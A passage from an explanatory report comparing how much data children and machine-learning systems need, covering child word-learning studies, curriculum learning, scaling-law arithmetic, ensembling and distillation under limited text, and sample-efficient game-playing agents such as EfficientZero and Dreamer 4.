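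This makes a child's achievement look harder, because children hear a narrow and peculiar sample of a language in one household and still learn to talk to people outside it. Feng and Frank suggest that children may need stronger built-in assumptions than GPT-2 has, or help from their senses and from other people, but their experiments don't test either idea. The recordings also held only 4.7 million words in total, while a child can hear tens of millions in the first few years. With the standard training settings, GPT-2 needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words to overtake the word-counting program, so most of the single-home models were trained on too little text to show what a neural network can do.

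### Why a later word takes less hearing

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and use it the next day. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measured this change and looked for it in neural networks.

His data are checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. He used five collections with at least three checklists per child, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Three of the collections are American, one is Norwegian and one is Japanese. He assumes that each word has a fixed difficulty and that each child has an ability that grows with age:

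ability at age t = the child's starting efficiency + κ × log(t ÷ 18 months) + a constant

probability that the child says a word = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The parameter κ (kappa) measures how steeply ability rises. Frank describes each word as a bucket that fills by one drop whenever the child hears it. If κ is 1, all drops are the same size, and a child who has heard 10% more speech has 10% better odds of saying any given word. If κ is above 1, later drops are bigger.

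Children's κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five collections. At a κ of 12, a child who is 10% older has about three times the odds of saying a given word. Suppose an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon". At 24 months, that chance would be 13% with a κ of 1 and 78% with a κ of 12. Adults say about the same number of words to children each hour throughout this period, so more speech can't explain the difference.

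Frank also fitted the children's data with κ held at 1. To match the slow start, that version had to spread the learning of the checklist words over more than 20 years, whereas children learn most of them between about 14 and 35 months.

Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how surprising each of about 600 checklist words remained as a model got more text, which gives a curve whose steepness is comparable to κ. The steepness clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across 180 separate models trained on half a million to 24 million words. When Frank applied the networks' measure to the children's data, the children's values were still far higher.

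The same result appears in the models' overall loss on these words. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict speech perfectly. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the avoidable loss, whether from one million words to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. A network's last million words therefore help it much less than its first million, while a child gets better at using each new million.

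Frank suggests two reasons. Children's memory and speed of understanding improve as their brains develop, so they take in more of each sentence. They also learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the cup and the whisk" can work out which object is the whisk. The second explanation fits Knoche's view, since it means that children soon have a lot of prior knowledge. But Frank's models could have built up such knowledge from the same kind of conversation and apparently didn't, which is closer to what Byrnes would expect.

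There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Parents filled in the checklists, and children may understand a word long before they can say it, so some of the steepness could come from learning to speak in general. Frank also chose his model because it fitted the data best. He didn't vary the children's experience, so the study can't identify the cause.

He also counts experience from birth, which affects the exact value of κ. If the speech a baby hears before ten months teaches it almost nothing about words, then useful experience grows proportionally much faster than age between 18 and 24 months. A κ of about 6 would then produce the same rise from 10% to 78%. That is still far above 1, and useless early months are themselves a kind of acceleration.

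The networks' κ of 1 also applies only to small models and small amounts of text. In-context learning gives today's large pretrained models something like acceleration, but it appears after training on far more text than any child hears.

### Through a child's eyes

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to train a network on a child's sight and hearing together. An Australian boy wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned from 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking hours, which gave 600,000 still pictures and 37,500 transcribed remarks.

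The network turned each picture and each remark into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more similar when the picture and the remark came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and pictures of balls end up with similar lists. Nobody labeled which object a remark was about, and often the object wasn't in view.

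The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures taken from the boy's video. Across 22 words, including "ball", "car" and "crib", it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%. The child-trained network scored only 35% on photographs of objects against a white background, which looked very different from the boy's video.

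A small part of one child's experience is enough for a neural network to connect some common nouns with their objects, without any built-in knowledge of language or objects. At least for such nouns, this disproves a strong version of the claim that children must be born with special principles for learning words. But a two-year-old typically says a few hundred words, including verbs such as "give" that no single picture shows. The network also received speech as written words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

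A. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video without any words. At their best, these networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million sorted photographs. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) introduced the BabyView video dataset and trained networks on its first 493 hours, recorded from many children. Performance rose with the amount of video but stayed below that of networks trained on carefully chosen pictures, and the shortfall was larger for vision than for language.

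This counts against the idea that children learn efficiently because they see so much. A few hundred hours is a small share of the 16,000 that a four-year-old has been awake, so a network trained on all 16,000 might do much better. But 493 hours of video already contain tens of millions of frames, and about a million chosen photographs were more useful. Hours of video in one kitchen repeat the same objects, and a network that only watches can't walk around a chair to see its back.

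### Easy lessons first

Children crawl before they walk and say single words before sentences, so many people have tried to train networks in a similar order, which is called curriculum learning. In *Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a made-up language. Some sentences were as simple as "boys see dogs". Others had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase the dog see girls", where the network had to retain the plural "boys" to predict "see" rather than "sees".

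The network failed when Elman trained it on all the sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he wiped its memory every three or four words at first and then let it remember for longer. Elman concluded that a young child's short memory might be an advantage, because it filters out sentences too complicated to learn from.

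Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the experiment and couldn't reproduce the benefit. Their networks learned as well or better from the full mixture, especially when the language followed rules about meaning as well as grammar, such as that the subject of "bark" is usually a dog. Such rules give the network clues to which words belong together, even in a long sentence.

The BabyLM results mostly agree with Rohde and Plaut. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried some kind of curriculum, ordering sentences by length, word rarity, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for another model to predict. Warstadt and colleagues report that most got no consistent improvement, though one did well. A team that systematically tested many kinds of curriculum won an award for its negative result. In 2025 curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, and the best entries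 again used other methods. The winner in the 10-million-word category did almost the reverse, concentrating on the words that were hardest for its model to predict.

A curriculum may fail because a network doesn't need protection from hard sentences. Its early errors on them are large but point in many directions, so they partly cancel out in a big batch, while the simple patterns it can already learn add up. A network taught in order may also partly forget the early material by the end, as the network in section two forgot about other animals while learning about penguins. Frank points out that parents don't carefully match their speech to a child's level, so a child's input may be less of a curriculum than it seems.

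A few results suggest the opposite. GPT-BERT, the strongest entry of 2024, trains on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its steps, then on 256 and finally on 512. This resembles Elman's growing memory, although many developers start with short passages because they take less computation. A separate contest for Chinese drew 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists a small model trained with a curriculum as one of three leading approaches. That doesn't prove that the curriculum made it successful.

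The evidence that training order matters is better for vision than for language. In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) trained networks on head-camera video from babies of different ages. The networks did best when they started with video from the youngest babies. The researchers traced the benefit to the simple, slowly changing scenes that babies see before they can crawl. Perhaps order matters more for vision because a young baby's view is different in kind from a toddler's, while short and long sentences contain much the same words and rules.

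In *From Infants to AI* (2025), Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman tested a different method that people also call learning in order. They first gave a network two ideas that babies acquire early, that some things are alive and that living things have goals. The network then learned to predict what would happen next in short scenes more accurately and from less data than one that started without those ideas. This benefit applies only to scenes where the two ideas obviously matter. It comes from the content of the early lessons, so the method is closer to EMPA's built-in concepts than to sorting sentences by length.

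### Grammar without much else

Several small models trained on a child's share of words have come close to human scores on BLiMP, so that many words is enough to learn most of the grammar it tests. But BLiMP only involves choosing the better of two sentences, which is easier than speaking, and some of the best models can't hold a conversation.

Knowledge of the world is much weaker. A test called EWoK measures this with questions such as whether a piano in front of Ali will be on his right or his left after he turns left. The models in *Baby Scale* scored 50%, the same as guessing, whether they were trained on speech from one family or all 20. The 2025 BabyLM entries were trained on far more text and still scored close to chance. Feng and colleagues did get improvement with up to 200 million words of conversations invented by GPT-4. Models may learn faster from these partly because GPT-4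 had already been trained on a large part of the internet.

By turning around, children presumably learn where a piano ends up relative to them, so a network's failure to learn this from text alone is weak evidence about how well it learns. Failure after training on several years of video and sound from a child's life would be stronger evidence, but nobody has recordings that complete.

Small models also struggle to understand what people imply but don't say. The philosopher Paul Grice described the unspoken rules of conversation, such as giving relevant answers and saying neither too much nor too little. A prize-winning study at the 2025 workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks these rules. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models improved with more text, but that those trained on 100 million words were still well behind children.

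The largest gap between children and these models is in learning something new from an example. The BabyLM organizers hoped to replace fine-tuning with a few examples in the model's input, but gave up because models of this size couldn't use them reliably. They cite earlier work that found the internal mechanism for in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That's about 19 to 38 times as many words as a child encounters by age 13. The figure comes from standard transformer training, and a different method might need much less. But a preschooler who has heard perhaps 30 million words can learn the word "ibex" from an example at the zoo, and so far no network trained on a comparable amount of speech has learned to do the same.

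## How far the data needs of language models have been cut

Larger models need less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, far more than any published model has parameters, so perhaps children need few words simply because their networks are big. Dwarkesh Patel discusses this argument and puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one connection counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times bigger, and models might catch up by growing another ten or a hundred times larger.

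Patel thinks size can't make up the difference, and his reason comes from a formula.

### What unlimited parameters would save

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it reads. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the largest model in that project:

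L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. The constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

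A run uses about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computation, a model that is 1% bigger therefore has to read about 1% less. The extra size lowers A/N^a by a × 1%, and the missing text raises B/D^b by b × 1%. At the best split between size and text (the "compute-optimal" point), these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So the parameter term is b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) times the data term. Now suppose someone adds parameters without limit. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returns to where it was. Because the data term depends on D^b, the model can reach the old loss with less text by a factor of

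(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a figure and refitted the formula. Their *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which reduces the saving to about 7 times.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited size adds about 0.08 to its loss, and its limited text adds about 0.075. A model of unlimited size would avoid the first amount, so it could match Chinchilla's loss even if limited text added nearly 0.16. It would need about 190 billion tokens, a little under a seventh of Chinchilla's training data.

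The exact constants make little difference to the saving. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the refit with 115 points from the same figure. It confirmed that the 2022 paper had greatly understated its margin of error, but also that the best model size and the best amount of text grow at about the same rate. With b held at 0.366, the saving stays between about 6 and 7.5 across the wider margin.

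Patel rounds the limit to ten and compares it with a human advantage that he puts at thousands to millions of times. With the brain's numbers, the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 4.05 for a network with 10¹⁴ parameters that read a childhood's 100 million words once. A network with 35 million parameters, less than a third the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, would do equally well after about a billion tokens. These predictions are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate far beyond the runs the formula is based on, which used at least 5 billion tokens.

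The limit is higher for a model that is small for the amount of text it is trained on. Developers often train such models because they cost less to run. The smallest Llama 3 model from 2024 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model of unlimited size could match it with 55 to 170 times less text, depending on the constants used. That is well above Patel's limit, which he states only for compute-optimal models, but far below the factor of 130,000 between Trinity Large and a child.

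### Repeating the text

The law describes training a single network with ordinary settings on text it reads once. Developers had little reason to train any other way while fresh text was easy to find. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation.

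An obvious way to manage with less text is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text for about four passes, after which its value declines. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and found that, with enough passes, its loss on new text began to rise. The model was overfitting, which means learning details specific to the training text, such as the exact wording of one page, at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere.

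Adding parameters also made results worse. Even when the researchers chose the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This contradicts the Chinchilla law, in which more parameters always lower the loss. With standard training on so little text, nobody could achieve even the sevenfold saving.

Weight decay is an old remedy for overfitting. It shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. This favors patterns that occur on thousands of pages over the wording of a single page. At the learning rate used for the largest models, the usual setting removes 0.01% of each parameter per step. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was about 30 times stronger, removing 0.32% per step.

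With that change, larger models again performed better, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text. But the gains soon approached a limit. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what standard training would achieve with 2.09 times as much text, and the fitted curve gives only 2.29 times for a model of unlimited size. At this scale, a brain-sized network would therefore have even less to gain under the better recipe.

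### Averaging several networks

More of the saving came from ensembling, training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li have a theory of why this helps. Any one of several clues is often enough for a good prediction, and a single network tends to learn only one of them. Networks trained separately learn different clues, so the average uses more of them.

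An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The best ensembles used somewhat overfitted networks, each trained with twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as would be best for a single network.

| Training on 200 million tokens | Text that standard training needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much |
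| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.29 times |
| Five averaged models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |

The paper's headline figure is 5.17, but the highest saving the researchers measured in this experiment was 3.75. Their baseline was strong because it already used the best model size and number of passes that standard training allows.

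The extra computation is large. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal choice is a model with about 10 million parameters, trained for one pass. If each of the five large models was trained for 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, together they took about 11,000 times as much computation as that small model. They probably took tens of times as much as the tuned baseline, which also used a big model and repeated its text.

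The researchers repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The estimated saving stayed above fivefold at all three sizes, and their fitted curves suggest that it would continue with more text. But Trinity Large was trained on about 10,000 times as much text as the largest collection they tried.

An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every prediction requires running every network. Distillation avoids most of this extra computation by training a new "student" network on the output of a trained "teacher". Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate new text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of that text and the original. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network.

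A single network could also teach another of the same size, and the student outperformed the teacher. This is surprising because the teacher's writing can't contain any fact about the world that was missing from the original 200 million tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the student combines the clues its teacher found with others it finds itself, so it behaves like a small ensemble. Whatever the reason, the first network clearly missed a good deal of useful information in the text.

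### Learning mathematics after pretraining

Kim and colleagues got their largest data saving with Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already pretrained. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of text from web pages about mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the whole collection with settings from an earlier study. The researchers estimated that their method needed 17.5 times less data.

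Much of this came from improving the earlier settings. With the same 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Repeating the text added another 1.3 points, and averaging eight models added 4.8. Strong weight decay didn't help.

This is still the fairest of their comparisons with people, because the model is trained broadly before it is trained on one subject. Patel argues that even a broadly trained model needs far too many examples to learn each new skill. In this case, developers could have used many fewer examples than they did, but 4 billion tokens of mathematics is still about 30 times the number of words a child hears by age 13.

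### A contest to learn slowly

In February 2026 a research group called Q Labs turned the same problem into a public contest. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words, and ranks their models by loss on new text. The name plays on "speedruns", in which programmers compete to train a model as fast as possible. One track has almost no limit on time or hardware.

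The contest measures savings against nanochat, a small open-source training program. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists nanochat's losses when trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens of text, from which one can work out how much text nanochat would need to match each record. According to the contest page, an hour on its standard machine, which has eight Nvidia H100 chips, provides 100 times the computation of nanochat's single pass.

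| Record in 2026 | Method | Loss | Text nanochat would need | Computation (nanochat's single pass = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 390 million tokens | 80 |
| February 27 | Eight of these models, averaged | 3.264 | 520 million | 670 |
| March 19 | Ten improved models with 1.8 billion parameters each | 3.045 | 1 billion | 8,800 |
| April 23 | A larger ensemble with further changes in design | 3.001 | 1.2 billion | 27,000 |

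Q Labs announced the tenfold saving in March, three weeks into the contest. Some of the improvement came from better designs, such as sending each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. Another entrant trained each new member of the ensemble partly on the predictions of the one before. But the returns were already shrinking, and between March and April, tripling the computation reduced the text needed by only about another sixth.

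### Hundreds of passes

Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, then looked for a way to build an ensemble with less computation. Networks that start from scratch each spend time learning the same basics. In *q0*, the software instead saves many versions of a network during one long run. In each cycle of the run, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, starts high and falls over two passes through the text. The software then saves a copy of the network and raises the rate again, which pushes the network away from the solution it had reached. Two runs, each with 64 cycles, produce 128 different networks.

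After the first few cycles, each version also learns from the one before it. Its training loss is 55% ordinary prediction error and 45% a penalty for differing from its predecessor's predictions. After "the cat sat on the", the training text might contain only "mat", but the predecessor's probabilities also show that "rug" would have been reasonable and "seven" wouldn't. Removing this step raised the final loss from 3.003 to 3.028.

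A short calculation on 132,000 tokens of unused text then sets the weight of each version's predictions. When the calculation was limited to eight versions, only two of those selected were among the eight best individually. The other six were selected because they predicted correctly where the rest were wrong.

With 256 passes in total, q0 matched nanochat on 1.2 billion tokens. With 960 passes spread over five runs, it reached a loss of 2.987, a 12.9-fold reduction in data. This appears to be the best published result in this setting. Its average score on three multiple-choice tests corresponds to a 16-fold reduction, but the tests are so small that the score is consistent with anything from about 13 to 18.

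The 12.9 figure is higher than the Chinchilla limit and much higher than Kim and colleagues' 5.17, mainly because nanochat is a weak baseline. Mandal and colleagues also trained their own 1.8-billion-parameter model normally. After one pass over its data, it matched nanochat trained on about 230 million tokens, and after four passes it matched nanochat trained on about 400 million. So a large, well-tuned model and a little ordinary repetition cut the data needed about fourfold, and the hundreds of extra passes and the ensemble cut it about threefold again.

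With 960 passes, the networks processed 96 billion tokens, which took at least 10²¹ FLOP. The small run in the first section of this report used a similar amount of computation on 100 billion tokens of text, about a thousand times as much text as q0 used. A developer who could get fresh text would do far better to use it. The finished ensemble is also slow to run, since the best 256-pass result used all 128 versions, although 16 did nearly as well. Distillation could probably shrink the ensemble, but Mandal and colleagues haven't tried it.

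### New text from old, and text about nothing

Another way to get more training data from a fixed collection is to write new documents based on it. Yang and colleagues introduced one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in 2025. Software first finds pairs of documents on related subjects. A model learns to produce one document of each pair from the other, then writes new documents based on the whole collection. Two articles about coffee, for example, may share ideas that neither states completely. The method trains a model directly on the relation between such articles, which ordinary pretraining treats as separate.

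Yang and colleagues tested the idea at a far more realistic scale than the Slowrun's, training models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Their baseline repeated the original text for the same total number of tokens, and another model was trained on 20 times as much distinct text. The synthetic documents improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as the extra real text did. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of text, that improvement matches what about six times as much real text would give. The method takes extra work to search for pairs, train the writer and generate the documents.

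Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and used text with no meaning. They generated sequences from cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step according to a rule. Each sequence followed a new random rule, which was hidden. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink too much or too little, because those were trivially regular or close to random. To predict later steps in the remaining sequences, a network has to work out the rule from the earlier steps and apply it.

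After training on only about 160 million tokens of this material, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from random parameters, so it needed about a third less text to reach the same loss. It also did better than a network first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The initial training adds little computation, and unlike the other methods, this one reduces both the text and the total computation needed.

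The gain is modest but relevant to the argument about evolution. Most of it was in the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, and it disappeared when the researchers reset those parts. So before it has seen any words, a learner can already have a useful general habit of looking for a rule and following it.

### A factor of ten, and a gap of thousands

Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 170,000 times as much text as q0. If q0's 12.9-fold saving applied at that scale, Trinity Large would need 1.3 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is still 10,000 times what a child hears. Frank estimates the gap between models and children at three to five orders of magnitude, so a saving of about one order would leave two to four. The savings from separate methods also can't simply be multiplied together, because ensembling, distillation and synthetic text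 all recover some of the same information that ordinary training misses.

The Slowrun's results can also be compared directly with a child's learning, since 75 million words is less than a child encounters growing up. With 960 passes, q0 correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25%. It scored 81% on another set of science questions and 68% on choosing the sensible way to do everyday tasks, where guessing scores 50%. So far, the best methods for learning more from a small text produce models that are much less capable than an ordinary 13-year-old, as the BabyLM entries were.

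A few of these multiples, such as the 17.5 times in mathematics, come from test scores. But most are based on how well models predict web text, which isn't what children learn to do. Web pages are full of surnames, prices, dates and product codes. As argued earlier about names and objects, even an ideal learner can't work out an arbitrary fact it hasn't met. It would therefore still have a high loss on web text after 100 million words, while a child can become a capable adult without knowing any of those product codes.

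People are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found when they asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web. If learning were measured by loss on web text, models would therefore outperform people, and the claim that people are thousands of times more efficient would make no sense. The Chinchilla law predicts this kind of loss, so it can't be used to estimate how much text a model needs to learn the things people do well.

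Patel's defender can reply that loss and useful ability usually improve together, as they did on the tests that Kim and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues used. That's true for multiple-choice questions but less clear for learning a new word from one example or keeping to a plan, which may depend on a tiny share of the tokens in a text. A method could make a model much better at these skills without noticeably changing its average loss, and none of these experiments tested for this.

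Nearly all the large savings also came from doing more arithmetic on each word. Trinity Large used about 10¹¹ operations for every word it read, and q0 used at least 10¹³. By the rough estimate in the first section, a child's brain performs about 4×10¹⁵ operations for every word the child hears, though most of that work has nothing to do with language. Models may have to do still more arithmetic per word to need as little text as a child. More passes of the same kind probably won't be enough, because going from 256 to 960 passes raised q0's saving only from 12 times to 12.9 times.

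## How quickly machines learn by acting

Games allow a cleaner comparison than text, because a person and a program can start the same game from the same screen and their hours of play are easy to count. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN received only the picture and the score, and it started learning each game with random parameters. It reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games.

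The professional player who set the human scores had practiced each game for about two hours. DQN had practiced each game for about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break, and its training replayed each frame about eight times on average.

In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues examined one of DQN's failures, a game called Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and cold water, and must get inside before the temperature runs out. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the professional. A later version eventually beat the professional, but after five hours it was barely better than pressing buttons at random, and after 100 hours it had reached only 8% of the human score. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

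Lake and colleagues acknowledged that people bring years of experience to a new game, an advantage that Dubey and Tsividis later studied. But even programs that start with no experience have learned far faster since 2015, because researchers found ways for them to learn more from each minute of play.

### Two hours of Atari

A standard test called Atari 100k gives a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, which takes a little under two hours at normal speed. Researchers then compare its score with those of a human player and of random play:

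normalized score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human player on both the average (1.90) and the median (1.16) after two hours of play. DQN scored 2.20 and 0.96 on the same games with 500 times as much play. In six years, researchers cut the experience needed for roughly this level of play about 500-fold, a much larger reduction than anyone has shown for text.

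*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved version made up of several neural networks that train together. One turns the screen into a short list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and the points the move will earn. These two networks form a world model, a learned simulator of the game, and training corrects its predictions against what happened in the game. A third network suggests good moves, and a fourth estimates how many points are still to come.

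Before each real move, the program plans inside this simulator. It picks several candidate moves, follows each one for a few imagined steps, drops the less promising half and explores the rest further. In tests with simulated robots, 32 imagined states were enough for each decision, while a rival method used 9,216. The move planning selects is usually better than the network's first choice, so training adjusts the network to choose it next time.

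The program also reuses old experience, which goes out of date as its play improves. Suppose that early in training it reached a good position in Frostbite and then fell into the water. The record makes the position look worthless, although the program might now jump safely to the next floe. EfficientZero V2 therefore returns to the old position and imagines playing on from it with its current skill. An imagined continuation of H moves gives the estimate

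value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H × V

where each r is the predicted points from one move, V is the estimated value of the last imagined state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. If γ is 0.9, three moves earn 0, 0 and 10 points, and V is 50, the estimate is 8.1 + 36.5, or about 44.6. The program averages many such estimates. Early in training the simulator is still poor, so the program relies on the real records instead.

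Wang and colleagues report that, after two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 times the human score, with a median of 1.29 times. The game-by-game scores they list give about 2.7 and 1.2 instead. EfficientZero V2 beat the human player on 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied widely.

| Game | Random play | Human player | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 |
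| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for nearly half of the total used to calculate the average. Knoche points out that the program does best where quick reactions earn points within seconds, and worst where a player has to explore a large space or carry out a long plan. On nine of the games, including the last four in the table, the human player beat all nine programs that Wang and colleagues compared.

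In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point only on reaching the far side. A score of zero means the program never got the chicken across, so its simulator had no example of a reward to learn from. Practicing in that simulator couldn't teach the program about the reward. The program first has to find the reward in the real game, which a person does almost at once by guessing that the chicken should cross the road.

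On Frostbite, EfficientZero V2 reached about a quarter of the human level in two hours of play, well above DQN's score after 924 hours. BBF, which uses a larger network and trains more often on old records instead of planning ahead, reached about half the human level in the same time. So a world model is not the only way to learn from little play.

### Minecraft without playing it

Minecraft is a much harder test. The player starts with nothing in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

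*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. As it played, it learned a model of the game world and practiced inside that model. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's speed of 20 steps per second.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recordings in which paid players' mouse and keyboard actions accompany the video. Training had three phases:

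1. The world model learned to predict how the picture changes after each action.
2. The program learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to predict when a task was complete.
3. It practiced the tasks inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with the predicted completions as rewards.

The researchers then ran the program in the real game for 1,000 attempts of an hour each, giving it a fixed list of items to get in order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven attempts. That success rate is very low, given that an experienced player can find a diamond in 20 minutes, but an earlier program that had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube video rarely got beyond making sticks.

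Dreamer 4 could also learn mostly from watching. In a separate test, the researchers hid the players' actions in all but 100 hours of the video. The world model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of picture quality, and 100% by another. When they gave it actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, it could still predict fairly well what the same actions would do in a lava-filled underworld it had seen only in video with the actions hidden.

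This matters most for robots, because a half-trained robot that practices in a real kitchen breaks things. A world model moves most of the practice into simulation, where mistakes do no damage. However, someone has to record enough real experience first, and 2,541 hours is more than a year of full-time work. The learned Minecraft also keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play in view, and the player's inventory sometimes changes for no reason.

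### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes doesn't think the machine's two hours should be compared with a person's two hours. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find this interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

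He accepts that imagined practice is valuable to an engineer with plenty of chips and little data, but thinks it is mostly irrelevant to comparing people with machines. Someone playing chess in their head pays little attention to their surroundings, so in people imagined practice largely replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

One reader of Knoche's post replied that people may also learn from mental simulations that are mostly unconscious and run much faster than real events. Byrnes finds this implausible, but there is some evidence for fast rehearsal in animals. When a rat runs along a track, some of its brain cells fire in a certain order, and they fire in the same order again during rest and sleep, many times faster. Byrnes's point about attention doesn't apply to rehearsal during sleep, because it doesn't replace any waking experience.

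Replay probably can't make up the whole difference, though. If a child's brain replayed the day's events for two hours every night at 20 times their original speed, that would add 40 hours of rehearsal to about 14 hours awake. The child would then have roughly four times as much experience as waking hours alone provide. In Byrnes's example, AlphaZero plays 400,000 imagined games for every real one.

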